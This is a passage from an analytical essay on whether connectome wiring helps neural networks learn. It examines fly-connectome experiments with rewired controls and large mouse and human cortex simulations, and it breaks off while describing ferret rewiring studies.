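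The same method would not work for something that only one fly had learned. A fly can learn to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock, but a map of another fly's brain would not reflect that experience. Even a map of the trained fly's brain would be useful only if the memory had changed something the simulation includes, such as the number of synapses.

None of these fly simulations can learn anything new, either. Each trial by Shiu and colleagues simulates one second of activity with weights that never change, so the simulated fly would respond to sugar the same way no matter how many times it had tasted it. Lappalainen and colleagues did change the strengths of connections, but they used gradient descent to find settings that the real fly already has from evolution and development. After training, the connection strengths in their network are fixed too.

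A simulation could test whether copied wiring helps a virtual animal learn. Researchers would add a rule for changing the synapses, pair an odour with a simulated shock, and see whether a virtual fly learned as quickly as a real one and made the same mistakes. They would then have to repeat the experiment with the same rule and different wiring to find out whether the fly's wiring had helped.

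## Experiments that change the wiring and hold the rest fixed

Several groups have run a version of this comparison in which engineers supply the learning method. They use a connectome as a mask, which specifies the connections a network may have, and let training find the weights. They then scramble the connections, train the scrambled network on the same task in the same way, and compare the scores. If the scrambled network does worse, the original topology gave the learner a useful inductive bias.

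The conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers scramble the wiring.

### Two ways to scramble four connections

Suppose a network has four neurons and four connections: A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C. It consists of two pairs, and the neurons in each pair signal to each other.

A random control places four connections anywhere. It might produce A→B, A→C, A→D and B→C. A then has three outgoing connections and no incoming ones, while C and D receive signals but can't send any. If this network fails at a task, that might just be because some of its neurons can't pass signals on.

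Degree-preserving rewiring avoids that problem. It exchanges the targets of two connections, so A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. Every neuron still has one incoming and one outgoing connection, but the network is now a single ring, A→D→C→B→A.

The swap also removes both two-way pairs, and a signal that leaves A now takes four steps to return instead of two. If the ring does worse than the original, either change could be the reason. Rewiring a brain-sized network changes many other things, such as how neurons cluster into groups and how far signals travel.

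The number of swaps also matters, because each swap moves only two connections. A network with a million connections will look much the same after a few thousand swaps.

### Arithmetic on a fly's wiring

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) give the strongest evidence that topology can help. They used a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25,582,938 connections. They ignored the synapse counts and signs, gave every connection a random starting weight, and trained all the weights by gradient descent. They did the same with degree-preserving rewired versions of the network, made with five swaps per connection, which left about 0.6% of the original connections in place.

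One task was to add two numbers whose sum was no more than 100. There are 5,151 such problems, counting 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 separately. The network trained on 3,584 of them, and the final test used 792 others. Cho and colleagues put each problem in the same set as its reverse, so the network couldn't solve a test problem by reusing a memorized answer to the reversed one.

Networks with the fly's wiring got 92.77% of the test problems right on average, compared with 67.93% for the rewired ones. All four runs with the fly's wiring, which ranged from 78.8% to 99.1%, scored higher than all eight rewired runs, which ranged from 63.6% to 72.5%.

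After training by gradient descent, the networks with scrambled wiring solved two thirds of the unseen problems, whereas always giving the same answer would be right only about 0.5% of the time. The fly's topology added another 25 percentage points.

For the other task, Cho and colleagues trained separate networks on a language of 100 words. Simulated touches, tastes, movements and pressures on the legs activated the model counterparts of the neurons that carry such signals in a real fly. Each network learned to describe these signals, for instance by reporting that a strong pressure on one leg came before a weak movement of another.

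The main test presented two events in one order and then in the reverse order, with a correct description of each order. To pass, a network had to give both correct pairings of order and description a higher probability than both wrong ones. Random scoring would pass 16.67% of the time. The fly's wiring scored 61.59% and the rewired networks 44.17%, averaged over four choices of which neurons received the words and produced the answers.

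The fly's wiring scored higher with all four choices, by 26 points with one and by only 12 to 16 with the others. The 26-point lead came with the choice that Cho and colleagues had used while developing their training settings, so tuning may explain part of it. They also used that choice to test 20 rewired networks, which averaged 46.56%. The best scored 58.85%, compared with 71.35% for the fly's wiring.

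The networks used their simulated senses. When Cho and colleagues substituted the sensations from a different example, the fly-wired networks' score on the tested examples fell from 60.94% to 19.27%. But their language learning was uneven. In a separate test of whether the networks detected a change in one detail, the fly-wired ones succeeded 59% of the time when an event's duration changed, but only 4% of the time when its speed changed.

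Cho and colleagues also trained a dense network, in which every unit connects to every other, on the language task. It scored 8.72%, which is below chance. A network that picks the same sentence regardless of the events fails this test every time, so the events probably had little effect on the dense network's choices. The dense network had about as many weights as the fly network but only 5,058 units, and it was trained with the same settings. A dense network could very likely learn a 100-word language with settings chosen for it, so the low score is weak evidence that the fly's wiring is better than ordinary AI designs.

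The comparison with rewired networks is much fairer, but it has the same problem as the four-neuron example. Rewiring reduced the share of connections that have a partner running in the opposite direction from 29.89% in the fly to about 0.5%. It also shortened the routes from the leg sensors to the output neurons from an average of 2.55 steps to 1.38.

Like the two-unit loop, such pairs can keep a signal going, which might help a network remember which of two events came first. If that explains the fly wiring's advantage, any sparse network with many two-way connections might do as well. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't identify which feature of the wiring helped, and they suggest controls that preserve two-way connections, communities of neurons, or the lengths of routes.

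### An advantage that disappeared

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Dhiman trained the fly visual network of Lappalainen and colleagues to report which way an edge was moving.

After five training steps, the fly's wiring had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a random network, but both had started with settings that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random settings, the random network's error was lower by 0.002. The fly's wiring still produced slightly less activity, which might save energy, but that advantage disappeared when Dhiman replaced the random network with a rewired one that kept each neuron's number of connections. Across five such rewired networks, the average error was 0.517, against 0.516 for the real wiring.

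*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) shows how misleading borrowed settings can be. It gave altered versions of the same visual network the cell properties and connection strengths that training had found for the real one. Every altered version did worse than the real network in all ten trained models. One was a mirrored version of the fly's wiring, and its error was 32% higher. With suitable settings, the mirrored network could do exactly as well as the real network does on the same videos turned upside down. Most of that 32% therefore probably comes from the mismatch between the mirrored wiring and the borrowed settings, not from the wiring itself.

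Dhiman was right to remove this unfair head start, but the corrected experiment was a very weak test of topology. It compared the networks after only five or ten training steps, whereas *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* gives about 250,000 for the original visual model. If Dhiman averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5. Neither network had beaten that after five steps, so both had learned almost nothing, and the topology had little chance to help.

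The rewiring also left at least two thirds of the connections in place. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of about 1.5 million connections, and each swap moves two connections.

| | Cho and colleagues | Dhiman |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps per connection | 5 | 0.17 |
| Original connections left after rewiring | 0.6% | At least 67% |
| Adjustable numbers in the network | 25.6 million | 734, plus a small decoder |
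| Training | Up to 100 passes through the sums, or 4 million words and symbols | 5 or 10 steps |
| Advantage of the real wiring over rewired networks | 25 points in addition, 17 in language | None |

The two results are compatible. Dhiman showed that bad controls alone can produce an apparent advantage, so there is good reason to distrust comparisons with borrowed settings or purely random networks. But Cho and colleagues used neither. Their networks all started from random weights, and the rewired ones kept every neuron's number of connections.

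### Walking

A fly's wiring might help more with controlling a fly's body than with arithmetic. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the map of an adult fly's brain to control a simulated fly body. They fixed the strength of each connection at its synapse count and inferred its sign from neurotransmitters. They trained the properties of the neurons, an encoder that fed in sensations, and a decoder that produced movements. The network first imitated an expert controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

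The digital sphinx walked well because of its trained decoder, whichever brain it had. Jin and colleagues largely avoid that problem because they gave their rewired and random networks the same training, so a good decoder would have helped those too. They also tried a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary network with four layers of 512 units. The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees. Turning speeds are in radians per second, and the fly walked at 3 cm/s in both turning tests.

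| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 | Turning at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly's wiring, all strengths equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

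Jin and colleagues' main comparison was unfair because the network with the fly's wiring had synapse counts and signs, while every connection in the rewired and random networks had the same strength. The row with equal strengths, from an appendix, is a better test of topology. The fly's wiring still does best in every column, but in the hardest test its lead over the rewired network falls from 5.3 degrees to 2.6, so about half of the original lead came from the strengths and signs.

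In another test, they kept the strengths equal and also removed the adjustable numbers describing each neuron's properties. The error at the fastest turn rose to 13.23 degrees, about the same as for the rewired network, which still had those numbers. For sharp turns, the fly's topology helped about as much as letting training adjust each neuron separately.

This is good evidence that a fly's topology can make it easier to learn to walk like a fly, but it doesn't show that walking requires that topology. The expert that all these networks were trained to imitate was an ordinary multilayer network.

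### Shortcuts across the brain

Scrambled wiring sometimes works better than the original. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the wiring of its brain. After signals had travelled for three steps, a simple decoder read the average activity of the Kenyon cells, which are in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. Training adjusted the strength of each connection, but only up to that connection's synapse count.

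Every network easily told blue circles from yellow ones. In a harder task, the networks learned to distinguish circles from stars on the left side of the picture and then had to do the same on the right. The network with the real wiring was correct 64% of the time, compared with 70% for an unconstrained random network and 50% for guessing. The random network was also better at judging whether a picture had more blue dots or more yellow ones.

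The likely reason is that random wiring contains many long connections. Signals in the random network reached almost every neuron, including the Kenyon cells, by the second step, but spread more gradually through the fly's real wiring. The main comparison allowed only three steps, which favours networks with shortcuts. Cho and colleagues allowed 64 steps for each addition problem, so a longer route would have hurt performance much less.

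A fly has to grow its connections and supply them with energy, which limits how many long ones it can have. Correig-Fraga and colleagues estimated the resources each connection needs by multiplying the distance between the two cell bodies by the number of synapses. According to their abstract, the fly's wiring is consistently more accurate than scrambled wiring that needs the same resources.

That is true only of some of their controls. One control removed connections from the unconstrained random network until its total wiring cost equalled the fly's, and it still outperformed the real wiring. The fly's wiring outperformed only the controls that also kept its mixture of short and long connections, and the margins were small. Correig-Fraga and colleagues built just one network of each kind, so chance in the shuffling could explain some of these differences.

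In one control, Correig-Fraga and colleagues left every connection in the fly's brain in place and only shuffled each neuron's synapse counts among connections of similar length. This network did worse than the fly's and came last of the five in the harder tasks, which suggests that some of the real brain's advantage came from the strengths of its connections.

The result should worry anyone who wants to build the best possible machine by copying a brain. As it evolved, the fly's wiring had to fit inside the fly's head and run on the energy from its food. Engineers have different limits, so a copy might include compromises they don't need.

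### Reservoirs

Many other comparisons use reservoir computing, which trains only the decoder. Testing many networks this way takes little compute, but the results have been inconsistent.

Damicelli, Hilgetag and Goulas (2022), in *Brain connectivity meets reservoir computing*, built networks from maps of human, macaque and marmoset brains and tested them on two memory tasks, including repeating a sequence of numbers. When they gave the real connections random strengths, the networks did about as well as randomly wired ones. The networks did worse when the strongest connections in the brain were also the strongest in the network. This deficit disappeared in much larger versions, provided that the connections between regions varied in strength.

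*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) also found no advantage for brain-based wiring over random wiring. The brain-based reservoirs used a map of the connections among 100 regions of the human cortex. Both types had to predict six chaotic systems, whose behaviour is very sensitive to small changes. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the settings of each type separately, which is fairer than using settings that suit only one, and the best networks of each type did about equally well. Tolle and colleagues note that an earlier study by Suárez and colleagues found an advantage for brain-based wiring on a memory task, and that the methods differed too much to say why the results disagree.

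Other results favour the brain's wiring over random wiring. *Cross-species connectome comparisons reveal the network attributes of memory capacity* reports that networks wired like the brains of flies, mice, rats and macaques had better memory and made better predictions than randomly shuffled controls. Morra, Flynn and colleagues (2023), in *Multifunctionality in a Connectome-Based Reservoir Computer*, found that a network with the wiring of part of the fly's brain was better than a random network at performing several incompatible tasks without any change to its connections. The random network didn't preserve each neuron's number of connections, so the fly wiring's advantage might simply have come from a few very well-connected neurons.

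The fly's wiring can also make a network more reliable. In Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2025), *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction*, reservoirs with the fly's wiring were less prone to overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training data that don't apply to new data. The researchers also tried the fly's topology with random weights, and random topologies with the fly's weights, and found that the topology and the weights both contributed. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026) found that fly-based networks kept more of their performance than random ones after losing neurons. It concludes that their extra self-connections, from a neuron back to itself, are enough to explain this. Self-connections can't explain the success of Cho and colleagues' network, because it had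 only 101 of them and the rewired versions kept them all.

In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Rewiring a brain map usually moves the weights as well as the connections, so a benefit that came from where the strong connections were can be wrongly attributed to the wiring. Bertamini and colleagues separated the two effects in maps of adult human brains and found that the placement of the weights explained most of the advantage, though the wiring still had a small but consistent effect.

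The wiring had a large effect in newborns, and the effect hardly depended on how early a baby had been born. It therefore probably doesn't require much experience of the world, which is encouraging for someone who wants to copy the species plan. However, an artificial design called a Watts–Strogatz network, which has mostly local connections and a few shortcuts, did as well as the brain's wiring or better when it had the same size, number of connections and weights. A short computer program could generate such a network without a brain scan.

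The human maps in these studies are also extremely coarse. Each unit in Tolle and colleagues' map is an entire brain region, so a negative result with that map is weak evidence about the wiring between neurons.

### The control that would decide

The best way to resolve the disagreement would be to repeat Cho and colleagues' experiment with a stricter kind of rewiring. Researchers could move each two-way pair of connections as a unit. In the four-neuron example, A⇄B and C⇄D would become A⇄D and C⇄B, so every neuron would keep its number of connections and all the connections would still run both ways. Researchers could also swap only connections of similar length, and reject any swap that greatly changed the distance from the senses to the outputs.

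They would then train many such networks from random weights until performance stopped improving, choosing the training settings separately for each type of wiring. The mirrored network would be a useful check, because under a fair procedure it should learn about as well as the original.

If the strictly rewired networks performed as well as the fly's, a builder would need only general statistics of the wiring, such as how many connections run both ways. If the fly's wiring still performed better, something in the exact pattern would matter, and a detailed map would be much more valuable. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) suggests the answer may depend on what the network is doing. In its simulation of a fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where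 inputs went and some patterns of activity in the mushroom body.

Even the exact wiring is hard to determine. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compared nine versions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Four came from different flies, and the other five were alternative reconstructions of the same flies, made with different proofreading, filtering or synapse-detection software. Reconstructions of one fly's circuit could differ about as much as the circuits of two flies, and networks trained on one version failed when the researchers moved them to another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to transfer weights between maps, but it should matter less to someone who trains a network from random weights, because training can adapt to whatever wiring the network has.

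All four of the main experiments with trained networks used fly wiring and small tasks involving sums up to 100, circles and stars, or walking. The networks also learned by methods that engineers designed. Gradient descent accounted for most of the performance in Cho and colleagues' experiment, and a network with a fly's own learning rules might make better or worse use of the same connections.

The human brain can sometimes tolerate drastic changes to its wiring. *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* describes patients who learned to speak again after losing the whole right hemisphere. These cases make it less likely that human abilities depend on every detail of the cortex's topology. They don't show that people can speak without the regions that normally handle language, because those regions were largely intact.

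Researchers have begun to extend this work to the mouse cortex. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) takes constraints for artificial networks from the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where about 12,000 excitatory neurons have both traced connections and recorded activity. According to *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026), two-way connections are more common in that piece of cortex than in a random network of the same density, as they are in the fly. If two-way connections are what helped networks with the fly's wiring learn to add, the cortex's wiring might help in the same way, but engineers could also put such connections into a network without copying a cortex.

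## Simulations of mammalian cortex, up to human scale

Researchers were simulating mammalian cortex long before anyone had mapped much of its wiring, so they had to make up most of the connections. Some chose them at random. A survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a rat-scale simulation with 58 million neurons and 461 billion synapses whose wiring was "completely random". Later projects have used far more biological data, but they still had to guess nearly all the connections between individual neurons.

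### A block of rat cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed simulations of rodent brains. Ten years later Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*, described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, from an area that handles touch. They had only sparse data on which neurons connect to which, so they filled in the rest by rule:

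1. Fill a virtual block of cortex with about 31,000 neurons, using the three-dimensional shapes of real rat cells.
2. Find the places where one neuron's axon comes close to another's dendrites.
3. Keep only enough of these possible contacts to match what biologists have measured in real tissue, such as the number of synapses that usually join a connected pair.

This produced about 8 million connections made of 37 million synapses. Fewer than 1% of the possible connections exist.

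Simulations of the block reproduced the results of a range of experiments on isolated tissue and living animals without anyone adjusting the parameters to match. The simulated neurons could also shift sharply between firing in sync and firing out of sync. These results are good evidence that general facts about cell shapes and synapse numbers explain much of how cortical tissue behaves from moment to moment.

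It's much weaker evidence about intelligence. The rules produce wiring that a rat might have had. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* analysed seven versions of this wiring, none of which includes connections that a particular rat formed through experience.

Such a small block also loses most of its input. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used a later version with 211,712 neurons, which still lacked most of their synapses because those would have come from outside the model. The researchers compensated by injecting random noise into every cell body. This kept the neurons firing at realistic rates, and the model responded realistically to a brief touch on the whiskers, but noise can't replace the information that a patch of cortex normally gets from the rest of the brain.

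### Markram's forecast

In 2009 Markram said that a detailed, working artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union backed a much bigger effort, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of about a billion euros over ten years.

Soon after the project began, in July 2014, about 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter against it. According to Scientific American, they objected to the project's core vision of how to simulate a human brain and to Markram's leadership style. Nautilus' *The big problem with big science ventures* reports that a mediation committee largely took their side the following year and called for a complete overhaul.

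Markram's ten years ended in 2019. That year Idan Segev, a neuroscientist who worked on Blue Brain, said the project had finished a model of the whole mouse cortex, but it had become too heavy for the project's supercomputers. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in December 2024, and neither had simulated a working human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the effort with useful tools and data, while Futurism writes that the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". Some results came out after the funding ended, including *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the later cortical model.

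The failed forecast is weak evidence against the claim that copying the cortex's wiring would be enough for human-level intelligence, because nobody built a copy of a human cortex to test. It does show that an expert can badly underestimate the work of building one.

### Training a mouse's visual cortex

Blue Brain's researchers wanted their simulated tissue to behave like real tissue. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, also wanted theirs to perform useful tasks. They used a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex that arguably combined more anatomical and physiological data than any other. It could solve a variety of visual tasks, including some in which the relevant information was spread over time, and it was very robust to noise.

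The model could do so only after Chen and colleagues had trained its weights by gradient descent. Its skills came from this training, while the biological data supplied the arrangement of the cells and how they respond.

A fair test of the sufficiency claim would allow this kind of training. The training worked, which shows that realistic cortical circuits can learn from methods that engineers invented for quite different networks. But many kinds of network can learn to classify pictures. Chen and colleagues report that their model withstands noise better than convolutional networks, but the two differ in their neurons as well as their architecture, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the wiring. To find out, researchers would have to scramble the model's connections and train it again, as Cho and colleagues did with the fly.

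### Wiring and activity from the same mouse

The MICrONS project's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, records which neurons actually connect. This gives modellers a better basis for wiring a simulation than rules about neighbouring axons and dendrites. Researchers had also recorded activity in the same cortex while the mouse was alive, so they can compare each neuron's activity with its connections.

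Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, used recordings of this kind to make what he calls a digital twin. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, mice watched hours of action films, including *Mad Max*, while Tolias's laboratory imaged neurons in their visual cortex. The researchers then trained an artificial neural network on the recordings.

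Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the twin of one mouse could predict the locations and types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers checked these predictions against microscope images of that mouse's brain. The Debrief adds that they applied the model to more than 70,000 neurons and had never trained it on anatomical data.

A neuron's responses therefore reveal a good deal about its place in the circuit, so recordings, which are possible in a living animal, might help fill the gaps in a wiring map. However, the twin doesn't copy the mouse's wiring. It uses the same kind of algorithm as ChatGPT, so evidently a network with a very different design can learn to predict how visual cortex responds. If the same were true of the rest of the cortex, a builder who wanted only to reproduce what the cortex does might not need its wiring. But predicting how a mouse's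 neurons respond to films is far short of reproducing what the whole cortex does.

Like Blue Brain's block, the map also lacks the cells elsewhere in the brain that send axons into the sample. It shows those axons only up to the sample's edge.

### A whole mouse cortex

Simulating the entire cortex of a mouse avoids some of those cut edges. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced, in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, that researchers had done this on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it needed 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes.

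Its neurons are much more detailed than those of the fly simulations. Each is a branching tree with many compartments, and the computer calculates the ion flow and voltage in each one. The data for the model came from two Allen Institute collections, one on cell types and the other on connectivity. Since nobody has traced every connection in a whole mouse cortex, the simulation can't contain the actual wiring of any mouse.

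The published animation shows the cortex at rest. The Allen Institute suggests using the model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks of neurons, but doesn't describe the simulated cortex seeing, learning or choosing anything. Yamazaki called the result "only the first step", and Arkhipov's long-term goal is to simulate whole brains, eventually including human ones.

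### A human-sized brain made from scans

Some groups have simulated as many neurons as the human brain has by using much simpler model neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, which has up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and runs on 14,012 graphics processors. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, like those in Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the fly brain.

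The wiring came from scans of one of the researchers. They divided the scanned brain into 3-millimetre cubes called voxels and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter, with an average of about 830,000 in a voxel of cortex. They took the probability of a connection between any two voxels from a diffusion scan, which follows the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres. Within each voxel of cortex, the researchers arranged the neurons in layers and connected them according to a circuit diagram based on the visual cortex of cats. They therefore relied on cortical uniformity across species as well as across areas.

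Within those limits, the connections between individual neurons were random. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, a diffusion scan can show that two places are connected but not which way the signals travel. The simulated cortical neurons have about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones can have 10,000.

Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, because the full model has trillions of synaptic strengths, too many to fit one at a time. They fitted it to functional MRI recordings, which measure changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They assumed that the synaptic strengths for neurons of the same type in the same voxel come from one distribution, and adjusted those distributions until the simulated signals followed the recorded ones. They then used the same distributions to choose strengths for the full model.

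In the resting brain, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The researchers had adjusted the strengths step by step to follow the recording, so the correlation mainly shows that the fitting worked. It doesn't show that the model could predict a recording it hadn't been fitted to.

### What the Digital Brain had to do

Lu and colleagues also tried one task. One of the researchers looked at 30 pictures and rated each for pleasantness on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation then had to produce similar ratings, as follows:

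1. Record the person's brain activity during the task.
2. Work out what input would make the simulated primary visual cortex match the recording.
3. Feed in that input and let the signals spread through the rest of the simulated brain.
4. Train a simple linear formula to predict the person's ratings from the activity of the real brain.
5. Apply the formula to the activity of the simulated brain.

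The resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the person's own, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

The Digital Brain received its input from a real visual cortex that had already processed the pictures, rather than from the pictures themselves. The formula that produced the ratings was also fitted to data from the same brain. As with the digital sphinx, much of the skill came from outside the simulated network.

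Averaged over the whole brain, the simulation's activity had a correlation of 0.53 with the recording, and regions with more connections to the visual input tended to match better. The coarse wiring therefore probably helped send signals to the right places. But Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the Digital Brain could learn, name an object, use language or solve a problem. It couldn't have learned, because they left out the changes in connection strength that learning requires, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

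### More synapses

In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger simulation than the Digital Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. As with the Digital Brain, the wiring between voxels came from scans. The researchers drew the synapse strengths at random from normal distributions. They left out learning because they think biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters for a whole brain.

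The reported results cover the speed of the computer and the brain at rest. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons in a normal version of the simulation and in an epileptic one, where the activity is more irregular and clustered. They also mention an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals. Doubling the number of synapses made the simulation bigger than the Digital Brain but gave it no new abilities.

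These simulations can save memory by regenerating connections instead of storing them. The connections are random, so when a neuron fires, the computer can use the same random seed to generate the same list of targets again. This wouldn't work for a real person's connectome, because no short formula would reproduce the connections that the person had acquired by growing up.

Markus Diesmann's team at Jülich, in Germany, plans to combine models of smaller regions into a simulation as large as the human cortex on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, according to Futurism. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their scaling tests used a randomly wired network. They also ran a model with real anatomical structure, but it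 has only about 4 million neurons and covers one square millimetre from each of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex.

### What size has not brought

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,200 | Cell shapes and rules |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Atlases of cells and connections |
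| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Scans, a cat circuit and chance |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Scans and chance |

The largest of these networks has nearly three million times as many neurons as the smallest, but it still produces only background activity. This indicates that connecting a human number of neurons in roughly the human pattern is not enough on its own to produce thought.

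Few serious supporters of copying the cortex ever believed it, though, and they have two good replies. One is that all four networks lack the real connections between individual neurons. If the important part of the cortex's design is in those connections, a network that is right only on average within each 3-millimetre cube could miss all of it. No simulation of this kind can test the full sufficiency claim, because no one has the wiring diagram.

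The other reply is that nobody trained these networks, and even Chen and colleagues' model of visual cortex needed training before it could do anything useful. An untrained network wired exactly like the human cortex might also produce only background activity.

The simulations closest to the human cortex in size are currently the hardest to train because they run so slowly. The Digital Brain takes at least 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so a twenty-year upbringing would take at least 1,300 years, and the extra computation required for learning would add to that. Faster computers will shorten this time, and a simulation might not need twenty years of experience.

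### How much of the human cortex anyone has mapped

The largest mapped piece of human brain is still a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and a whole brain has about 1.4 million times that volume.

Storing the finished wiring diagram would be easier than making it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 100 bits for each synapse, enough to record what it connects, its strength, its type and its position on the dendrite, or about 2 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. A group at Jülich has already trained an AI model on more data than that, using 6.5 petabytes of images from 21 post-mortem brains, according to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*. Those images show how cells are arranged but not which ones connect. Mapping the connections still requires slicing and photographing the whole brain, so the scan would probably remain a large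 physical undertaking, though a feasible one, according to the emulation essay.

Scanners that are safe for living people record far less. Functional MRI is good at showing where activity happens but poor at showing when. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons, can track changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them poorly. Feng and colleagues note that no method captures individual spikes, structural connections and whole-brain activity at the same time.

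### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to get around these limits by combining the two kinds of scan. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the donor-funded Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. Nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

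The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lays out ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgments from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers will then train a large artificial neural network to predict their brain activity and behaviour. They hope to use this model to learn how the brain works and eventually to test treatments for brain disorders. The model will copy what brains do, but its connections won't come from a wiring diagram.

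The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) covers a wider dispute about models of this type, on which several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars. In it, Bing Wen Brunton, who worked on the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault, who examined the viral fly videos, disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

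The boldest part of Stanford's plan is its "super-resolution hypothesis". The institute proposes that a model made to match both kinds of scan and a rich record of behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scan can show, perhaps as well as electrodes inside the brain would.

The mouse twin gives this some support, since it inferred facts about anatomy from activity alone. But its makers had recordings of individual neurons, whereas a scan with millimetre resolution blends all the neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about 31,000 by the Digital Brain's figures, into one signal. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations are also discouraging, since their student networks couldn't predict unrecorded neurons without the connectome. Stanford's network will also lack a connectome, although it will have far more data and a record of behaviour.

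Even if the hypothesis is correct and the twin could watch a film, remember it and describe it as a person does, it would have learned these abilities from recordings of people, using an architecture that engineers chose. Its success would count against the idea that these abilities require cortical topology.

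## Comparisons among natural brains

Surgery, injury and more than 300 million years of separate evolution have produced differences in wiring that no engineer could arrange, in brains that see, learn and solve problems. But comparisons among these brains are much less controlled than experiments on artificial networks, because when the wiring of a living brain changes, other things usually change too.

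### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The ferret experiment that Hawkins used to argue for a uniform cortex came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. In one-day-old ferrets, the researchers cut off the input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and destroyed a part of the midbrain that normally receives signals from the eyes. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input, even though the researchers had not operated on the cortex itself.

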